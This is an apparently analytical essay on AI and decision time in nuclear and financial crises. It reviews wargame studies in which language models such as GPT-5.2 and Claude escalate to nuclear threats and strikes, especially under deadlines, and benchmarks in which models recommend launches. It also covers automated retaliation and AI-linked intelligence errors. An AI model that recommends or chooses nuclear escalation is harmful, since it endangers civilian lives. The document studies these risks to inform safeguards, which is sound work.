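GPT-5.2's median peak in the open-ended games was 175 on the escalation ladder, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it rose to 900, between the two most serious threats. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game, so Claude's results probably got worse because GPT-5.2 behaved differently.

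In one standoff with a 12-turn limit, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would do nothing worse than set off a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead escalated to 850 and won outright.

Payne reports that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. His measure counts every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, so a game could count even if GPT-5.2 only threatened to strike, but the change is still very large.

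GPT-5.2's restraint lost it games but made the simulated world safer. When GPT-5.2 played itself in an open-ended game, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. But no model chose any of the eight concessions in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing badly.

Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that human raters like, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but didn't prevent it from doing so. Even when GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes at once, it wrote that it would avoid cities. Payne can't confirm the role of training from outside the company.

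### Two accidental nuclear wars

Three all-out nuclear attacks took place, all in games with a deadline. Gemini chose one. GPT-5.2 launched the other two because of a rule Payne had added to represent accidents.

Any action at 125 or above had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the action up one to three steps, and only the side responsible learned that it was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and accidents raised both to 1000.

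This works much like exposure time in a real crisis. At a 10% risk per turn, the chance of at least one accident in ten turns is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but an accident could cause all-out war (level 1000) only from level 725 or higher. The deadline games were shorter on average (11 turns against 22), but GPT-5.2 spent part of them at levels high enough for one accident to cause all-out war.

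The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals include simulated accidents, and that these accidents could only make things worse. The first objection is fair, because an accident isn't evidence of what a model would choose. The second has some merit too, because real accidents can also interrupt an escalation, as the searchlights on the submarine B-59 did if Arkhipov's account is right.

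The rule also makes Claude look a little more restrained than it was. Claude never chose all-out war, but it went to 850 ten times, and an accident of two or three steps from there would have caused one. If each of those turns had a 10% risk of an accident, and one, two and three steps were equally likely, the chance of escaping every time was

(1 − 0.1 × 2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 50%.

### Was the deadline responsible?

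Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. The open-ended games were about keeping allies' confidence or a rising power challenging a declining one. Some of the deadline scenarios were more frightening. In one, each side read that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Another included a warning of a coup and the statement that "all options must be considered". A model might resort to nuclear weapons after reading either of these even if it had unlimited turns.

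Half of the games with a deadline ended more than two turns before the deadline. One of GPT-5.2's accidental wars happened on turn 5 of a scenario with a 15-turn limit.

The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a contest over mineral deposits. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything, though nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in this scenario, with peaks of 450 and 725. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 read the warning of an enemy first strike, had no enforced deadline, and held back. Those rounds would be a better comparison, but he gives no figures for them.

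Chance is a possible explanation, though not a very likely one. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, the probability that all six would be deadline games is

C(8, 6) / C(12, 6) = 28/924 ≈ 3%.

Easier opponents don't explain GPT-5.2's better results in the deadline games. It faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, more often in those games, but its record against Claude alone also went from three defeats to three wins. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on all his findings. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

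### A deadline without a clock

The deadline in these games was a turn number, and the models had no less time to think as it approached. GPT-5.2 went through the same three steps on the last turn as on the first, but it could no longer recover from a loss. On turn 15 of a mineral game, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat".

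Payne's study tests one part of time pressure, the fear that a loss is about to become final. Germany's generals felt a similar fear in 1914, when they thought each day's delay helped Russia. Petrov's problem in 1983 was different. He had only minutes to work out whether an attack was happening, and Payne's games can't show how a model would handle that.

GPT-5.2 didn't always escalate when a game was about to end. In the 40-turn game against itself, the side that was behind knew play was about to stop but stayed at a low level of escalation. It hadn't been told that the last turn would settle everything. This is only one game, and the other side was equally cautious, but it suggests that the stakes attached to a deadline matter more than the deadline itself. If people respond in the same way, an ultimatum could be dangerous even when it leaves the other side plenty of time to think.

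An experiment on deliberation would keep the deadline the same and vary how much the model reasons before it answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closer to this, although its experiment was mainly about language. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the final round of a contest against a state that couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs, including runs where its side was already certain to win.

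Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent. When its side was winning, it launched in 40% of runs. When Touchent added an instruction to "think, reason, and write" all its analysis in English, it launched in 93%. Touchent thinks deliberate analysis in English made the model focus more on winning. But with the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it launched in only 37% of runs and often mentioned the harm to people in its reasoning.

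The content of the model's reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it had instructions to reason. In the original English runs, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. But Touchent didn't vary the length of the reasoning, and every run took place in the last round, so the experiment can't measure the effect of extra thought or of a deadline.

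### Other wargames with AI players

Research on this question began with much older models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The simulated crisis lasted 14 days and offered 27 possible actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

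In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by the scenario's wording. Payne's own study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have reacted to his deadlines the same way.

A later wargame suggests that the models' instructions may explain much of the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the instruction led to nuclear use.

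They ran each version only a few times. They also let players describe their own moves, whereas Payne had them choose from a menu, and they don't know which difference from his study mattered. Still, their result offers another explanation for Payne's. The mineral scenario gave GPT-5.2 both a deadline and a clear definition of victory, and the definition may have had as much effect as the deadline.

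*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and shows of resolve, and has much less about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Payne's results suggest that both explanations are partly right, since GPT-5.2's behavior varied widely between scenarios, and models also behaved very differently from one another in the same scenario.

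The format of the test also greatly affects how often models choose nuclear strikes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 76 crises. Each crisis was a single multiple-choice question, with no points for winning. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8–22%. GPT-5.2, which almost always chose a nuclear strike in Touchent's test, almost never did in this one.

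Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option. This increased GPT-5.2's nuclear threats and strikes by only about 4 percentage points. Frightening wording may explain less of the change in Payne's games than it first appears to, but a single question is a poor test of how a model acts when it is losing a long game.

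### What does the 95% figure mean?

Payne found what he calls tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, meaning that at least one side took an action at 450 or above. According to the LessWrong post, such actions made up at most 11% of even the most aggressive model's total. The 95% figure spread widely, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) wrongly takes it to mean that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling, a lower step that at least one side took in every game.

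An AI Frontiers article mainly criticizes such studies for imagining a situation that won't arise. It argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine or blindly follow its advice, and that American law calls for keeping a human involved. It says researchers should worry more about arms races, miscalculation and faster weapons.

Payne agrees with the first point. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions. AI Frontiers is less convincing on that risk, because a president could reject all advice from AI and still choose from options that a staff officer had used AI to draft.

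The options might also vary by chance. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer with little time might ask only once and never see the other answer.

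## Will AI leave leaders more time or less?

AI could save minutes for the officers who judge a nuclear warning, but the leader won't necessarily get extra time to decide. A rival's faster forces may cancel out the gain, or commanders may use the time to do more instead of thinking longer. In finance, runs had already become much faster by 2023, and AI could make them even faster.

### The Cuban crisis in 31 hours

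William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine history after 1925 happening ten times faster. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

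The 31 hours are the 13 days usually given for the crisis, divided by ten. The 20 minutes look too short, since they imply that Kennedy took only a little over three hours to reply to Khrushchev. Khrushchev's demand about the missiles in Turkey arrived on Saturday morning and Kennedy's reply went out at 8:05 p.m., so at ten times the speed he would have had at least 48 minutes. ExComm's four days of argument before Kennedy chose the blockade would have shrunk to about ten hours.

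MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, history would turn out the same. They worry that technology will speed up and people won't. In a second version of their thought experiment, technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

### Do events speed up more than people?

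AI would have made parts of the 1962 crisis much faster. Software could have interpreted the U-2 photographs, prepared targets for the pilots and translated Khrushchev's letters. But Soviet crews would still have needed days to get the missiles ready, and ships wouldn't have crossed the Atlantic any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to bring faster progress in mathematics and simulation than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

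Faster staff work could have been dangerous in that crisis. The earliest planned air strike was on Saturday, partly because analysts were still studying photographs. If they had identified the targets by Tuesday night, Kennedy could have bombed the missiles on Wednesday, when he probably still wanted to. But AI could also have drafted the legal case for a blockade and the procedures for stopping ships by then, so the more cautious option would have been just as ready.

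A little arithmetic shows how much AI would have to help. Suppose a government needs ten hours to respond to a threat: six to collect and analyse information, and four for leaders to read, argue and decide. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the government needs

6/10 + 4 = 4.6 hours,

so it responds about 2.2 times as fast. If events move only twice as fast as before, its leaders are under slightly less time pressure. If events move ten times as fast, leaders who used to have ten hours now have one, and they still need 4.6. Even instant analysis would leave the four hours of human work. (All these numbers are invented.)

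So MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion could hold even if people get faster, but it requires events to speed up more than governments do. That is more plausible in some areas than in others. A land-based missile still takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and better software won't change that. Bank runs, by contrast, had become far faster by 2023, while bank supervision was still slow.

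If events moved faster, leaders would also have less time to learn between crises. The Washington-Moscow hotline opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. If diplomats had worked at their usual pace while everything else moved ten times as fast, more than eight years' worth of events would have happened before it opened.

### How AI could add time

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes ways AI could help at several points between a missile launch and a president's decision. Software could combine satellite, radar and other data faster than analysts can. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with the heat of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a broken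 sensor.

Faster detection would save at most about a minute, because American satellites can already see a missile's exhaust about a minute after launch. Shortening the time officers take to judge the warning would save more.

Past false alarms suggest that some of these tools would work better than others. In June 1980, a fault-detection program might have quickly spotted the erratic numbers on the screens. NORAD's staff could soon rule out an attack but couldn't explain the warning, so an early diagnosis might have kept the Pacific Command's plane on the ground.

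Comparing a warning with known attacks is riskier. The 1979 alarm came from data designed to look like a Soviet attack, and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 looked like a Trident missile on Russian radar. Software might have found a good match in both cases. Its training data would also have come mostly from peacetime, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the key challenges for making nuclear AI safe.

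To give leaders extra hours or days, AI would have to spot an attack before the launch. The KGB's Project RYAN tried to do this by counting parked cars and blood drives. AI could count far more things, far more accurately, but RYAN's main problem was that its officers had no good way to tell what the alarming facts they collected meant. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a hypothetical modern version, in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving and a worried official wonders whether the other side is preparing something. The official has received the warning earlier but still doesn't know whether the launchers are on exercise.

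### More options, faster

AI could also give leaders worked-out options within minutes. That might have helped in 1962, when ExComm needed days to turn the idea of a blockade into a plan. But which options are listed can change what people choose, even when all the facts are accurate.

Slovic and Lin describe an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. It could also end the war sooner, without losing more troops, with a nuclear strike on a city. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Later, everyone compared the two strikes and the ground war side by side.

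| Options shown | Preferred the strike killing 100,000 | Preferred the strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ground war and one strike | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Ground war and both strikes | About 35% | 5.1% |

People who saw only one strike hardly distinguished between 100,000 deaths and 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. When people saw both strikes, almost all of them rejected the larger one, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. Slovic and Lin think the larger strike made the smaller one look better.

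That effect seems fairly small, since support for the smaller strike was only about three percentage points higher than among people who had seen it alone. Most of the rise in the total came from people who had first seen only the larger strike and could now choose a less terrible one. The respondents were also members of the public, without a president's advisers or a deadline. Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful about software that fills a screen with military options. Kennedy's choice depended partly on having a non-nuclear option that his staff had worked out as carefully as the air strike.

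### How AI could take time away

Slovic and Lin also worry that warnings, images and interpretations could arrive faster than people can digest them. A leader might then have more to read in the same number of minutes. Leaders in July 1914 coped badly with a similar flood of messages. AI could summarise the messages, but the leader would then depend on the summary.

Machine reactions could also remove the delay before each side notices and answers the other's alerts. In November 1983 Perroots learned about the Soviet air alert two and a half days after it began. Sources disagree on the dates of Able Archer, so by then the exercise was either nearly over or barely under way. Because the intelligence arrived slowly, American forces did not react while the Soviets were nervous. Suppose each side takes 12 hours to notice the other's latest alert and answer it with one of its own. Five such steps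 take two and a half days, which is enough time for somebody to telephone the other side. If software detects each alert and recommends an answer within ten minutes, the same five steps take 50 minutes.

A government may feel pressure to use such software because its rival uses it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI could compress decision timelines until people have to rely on it to keep up. Mobilisation worked in a similar way in 1914, when one government's early start left its neighbours with less time. A government that adopts fast AI to protect its own decision time may shorten its rival's, and the rival will probably do the same.

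This is still mostly a forecast for nuclear forces. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that adding AI to nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon in June 2026, although work continued on uses such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. The Pentagon was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But a president in a nuclear crisis would also rely on ordinary intelligence analysis, so AI could affect the decision without being part of the launch system.

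### Who gets the minutes?

The next table is a timeline of a warning of a land-based missile attack, from the first report to the last moment when a president could launch before the warheads land. The numbers are invented, but they roughly match the 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the 3 to 7 minutes for a president's decision.

| Minutes | Without AI | AI speeds up the assessment | AI speeds up the assessment, but missiles arrive sooner |
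|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the first warheads land | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| Officers judge the warning | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Officers reach and brief the president | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left for the president | 5 | 9 | 2 |

In the middle column, the president gets all four minutes that AI saves. That would nearly double the decision time to nine minutes, which is still far too short for the kind of argument ExComm had. In the last column, the rival has moved its missiles closer or built faster ones, so the president has less time than before.

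Even if the rival does nothing, the president might not get the minutes AI saves. Officers could keep them for a second check, which may be the best use. In 1979 and 1980, officers found the errors before any president had to choose a response. An earlier warning is useful only if officers have finished checking it. If AI cut the assessment to two minutes and officers then called the White House immediately, a president might hear about false alarms that they would otherwise have dismissed.

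Commanders could instead use the time AI saves to do more. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the cause was probably outdated data. The school was one of 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every 86 seconds, in a barrage that the Pentagon's AI command system, Maven, had helped make possible. Many people can review targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

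The case suggests that much of the saved time went into hitting more targets rather than checking them. Unlike Petrov, the attackers didn't face a possible incoming missile, so they could have hit fewer targets on the first day and spent longer checking the information behind each one. Maven's exact part in the mistake remains unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

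### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that American forces had begun planning to intercept the ship. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence report had "almost started a war".

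The case does fairly well on the credit test. Early on, officials favoured boarding a Chinese ship, which was more dangerous than leaving it alone. They changed their plan because someone discovered the error, and that took time. But nobody has said publicly how the error was found or how long officials would have had before the boarding. Keating reports that military planes were already in the air. There is also no proof that boarding one ship would have led to war, and the person who claimed it would may have had a reason to make the episode sound dramatic.

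A shortage of time may not have caused the mistake. A cargo ship is slow, so an analyst would normally have time to check what it is carrying. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, but that is hard to confirm without knowing how the analyst used the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always hidden the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from. If she is right, a commander reading the report had no reason to ask for more time.

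### Automatic retaliation

A government could also avoid the president's five-minute problem by arranging for retaliation without the president. The Soviet Union came close to this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and then couldn't contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer operating it. A person still made the final decision, but a computer determined when that person got the authority to make it.

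Perimeter may have given Soviet leaders more time to decide. A leader who fears that an attack will kill everyone able to order retaliation has a strong reason to launch on warning. If retaliation is certain, the leader can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Nicholas Thompson reported in Wired in 2009 that Perimeter was built partly to give leaders that time.

Suppose a warning in a tense week has a 37% chance of being real, as in the earlier example, and that the country has a 50% chance of being able to retaliate if its leader waits. Waiting then carries a

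0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 19%

chance that an attack goes unanswered. If a system like Perimeter raises the chance of retaliation to 95%, that figure falls to about 2%. Launching at once would still mean a 63% chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. The leader has much less to fear from waiting.

There is little evidence that Perimeter made leaders more willing to wait in a real crisis. By most accounts it entered service in 1985, so it can't explain why Petrov's alarm ended safely in 1983. It didn't stop Russian leaders from opening their nuclear briefcases in 1995, though they did wait. Submarines that can survive a first strike give a leader the same reason to wait, without the risk that a broken communications link and a false reading could cause a computer to transfer launch authority to the wrong person.

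Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned about automated threats that help an aggressor. They surveyed British members of parliament and the public about a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Such a threat is usually hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. When the scenario had Russia automate the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

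These answers are about an imaginary crisis, and a real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off. If it succeeded, it would give up its own decision time and leave its enemy with all the responsibility for avoiding war. During the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev reportedly threatened to have submarines destroy American ships, then agreed four days later to withdraw his missiles. If he had automated that threat, he could not have taken it back when he found terms he could accept.

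The American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, argue that the United States needs a dead hand too, to deter nuclear attacks on Washington. That aim is defensive, like Perimeter's, but other governments can't easily tell whether a system built for retaliation might later be used to enforce a threat.

### Faster runs

Financial firms have a stronger reason than armies to let machines act alone, because slow trading loses money every day, while acting slowly hurts an army only in war. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their account, each firm under stress has to either stay in the market or sell, and if it sells, it should do so as fast as possible, because the first sellers get the best prices. AI can make that decision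 almost immediately, and firms with similar systems and data may make the same one at the same time. A crisis that once took days or weeks might then take minutes or hours. AI may also make markets calmer in ordinary times, so the danger would be easy to overlook.

The incentive to run first existed before AI, and Bear Stearns's lenders acted on it. AI would change how long officials have to respond. Suppose a bank can raise $30 billion before it fails. At Washington Mutual's rate of withdrawals in 2008, the bank would last 25 days. At Silicon Valley Bank's rate, it would last about 18 hours. If AI made withdrawals ten times faster than at Silicon Valley Bank, it would last less than two hours, and officials couldn't count on having a weekend to respond.

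Central banks take the risk seriously but have little evidence that it has materialized. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. It also said that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and act in ways that make it more likely. But in a 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. The share has probably grown since then.

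Danielsson and Uthemann want financial authorities to have their own AI, linked directly to private firms' systems, and emergency lending that starts automatically when a market meets agreed conditions. The last idea has some support from 2008, when the lending programme that the Fed set up for investment banks in March probably helped Lehman survive until September. A facility like that could work at any speed if officials had already agreed on the collateral. Circuit breakers could also give officials a few minutes, though a halt alone wouldn't remove investors' reasons to sell.

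However, firms would know the conditions in advance and might take more risk because they expected the loans. A capable trading system might even push a market towards the trigger. Officials would also have no chance to notice that a particular crisis was different. Automatic lending seems safest for a shortage of cash at firms with good collateral, and less suitable for a firm like AIG, whose problems officials had hardly studied.

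### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Most nuclear policy on AI concerns the decision to launch. It says much less about the information that reaches the person making it.

| Measure | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi announced it in November 2024 | Doesn't cover other nuclear powers |
| US policy of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions | Part of a defence law from December 2024 | A statement of policy, not a detailed ban |
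| US ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | In the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | Doesn't ban AI from nuclear targeting |
| US ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June 2026 | The Senate committee left it out |

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June. The draft calls for a record of failures and near misses involving military AI. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its own version by mid-October, but they could compare it only with the Senate committee's draft.

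Scharre and Depp call the agreement with China a valuable first step. Chatham House suggests extending it to every nuclear-armed state, or asking leaders to make the same promise separately. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments now have to turn the broad principle into working safeguards. Past near misses give some idea of which safeguards would help.

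### Keeping people in control, with something to check

Keeping the launch decision in human hands is sensible. Officers kept the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 from leading to a launch, and a machine that launched in response to them would have started a war. But people were also in full control on the Vincennes, and they shot down an airliner. Requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee that the person making it has enough time or correctly understands what is happening.

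Independent sensors have a better record. They showed both American alarms to be false within a few minutes, and Petrov's position was difficult because he had only one useful source. If AI combines every sensor into a single assessment, officers should still be able to see at least one source that the software hasn't processed. They would also need to practice using it, because a check that nobody has performed for years will be slow in a crisis.

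Fail-safe reviews can show whether such checks exist. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic studies of how a nuclear system could fail by accident or be used without authority, and wants every nuclear-armed country to include AI in them. Independence matters because Defense Secretary Brown's assurance that the 1979 fault couldn't happen again proved wrong within four months. An outside reviewer might have asked more generally how false data could reach the screens, and perhaps noticed that the routine test messages looked just like attack warnings.

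AI makes these reviews harder. A system may behave differently after an update or in new conditions, so reviewers would have to repeat them often. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate bill would give much of the testing of autonomous weapons and military AI to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds. A record of near misses would also help, if people report them. NORAD had kept count of its warnings, so Hart and Goldwater could show in 1980 how rarely one went beyond the first conference.

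### Giving up launch on warning

If a president doesn't plan to launch before the warheads land, the president can take hours or days to respond, and most of the table of minutes no longer matters. No AI system that speeds up assessment could add nearly as much time. Giving up launch on warning would also make false alarms less dangerous, whether a faulty chip or a chatbot caused them, however fast the assessment.

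Waiting risks losing missiles and command posts to a real first strike, which matters most to a country that has few submarines or doubts its communications. That risk is the case for spending money on forces and command posts that can survive a strike. They give leaders a reason to wait, as Perimeter did, but let them change their minds.

### Plans and clocks

Governments can do some of their thinking before decision time begins. In March 1933 Roosevelt's officials adapted a currency law from 1908, so the banks needed to stay closed for only about a week. But the mobilisation plans of 1914 left Russia's and Germany's rulers with almost no choice except a large war. Plans save time safely when they contain several real options, including a way to pause or reverse. AI could help officials write and test many more such plans in quiet months, when there is time to find the flaws. MacAskill and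 Moorhouse similarly recommend building decision-making tools and educating decision-makers about AI before events speed up.

During a crisis, software could show how uncertain its conclusions are and where each piece of information came from. That would address Schneider's complaint about intelligence reports. On the Vincennes, a label saying "ascending" might have been enough. The leader would have to see this information on the display too, because a general's spoken summary can leave out the doubts that an analyst saw on the screen.

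Software could also show how much time is left, but a countdown can do harm. The timers in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment made people accept more of the AI's bad advice, and leaders who feel rushed may decide well before they have to. A safer display might show when each option would expire and why, so that a president could see that a strike would still be possible tomorrow. Nobody has shown that this works in a real crisis, but researchers could test it with experienced officials in the same kind of simulation they would use to measure the value of extra time.
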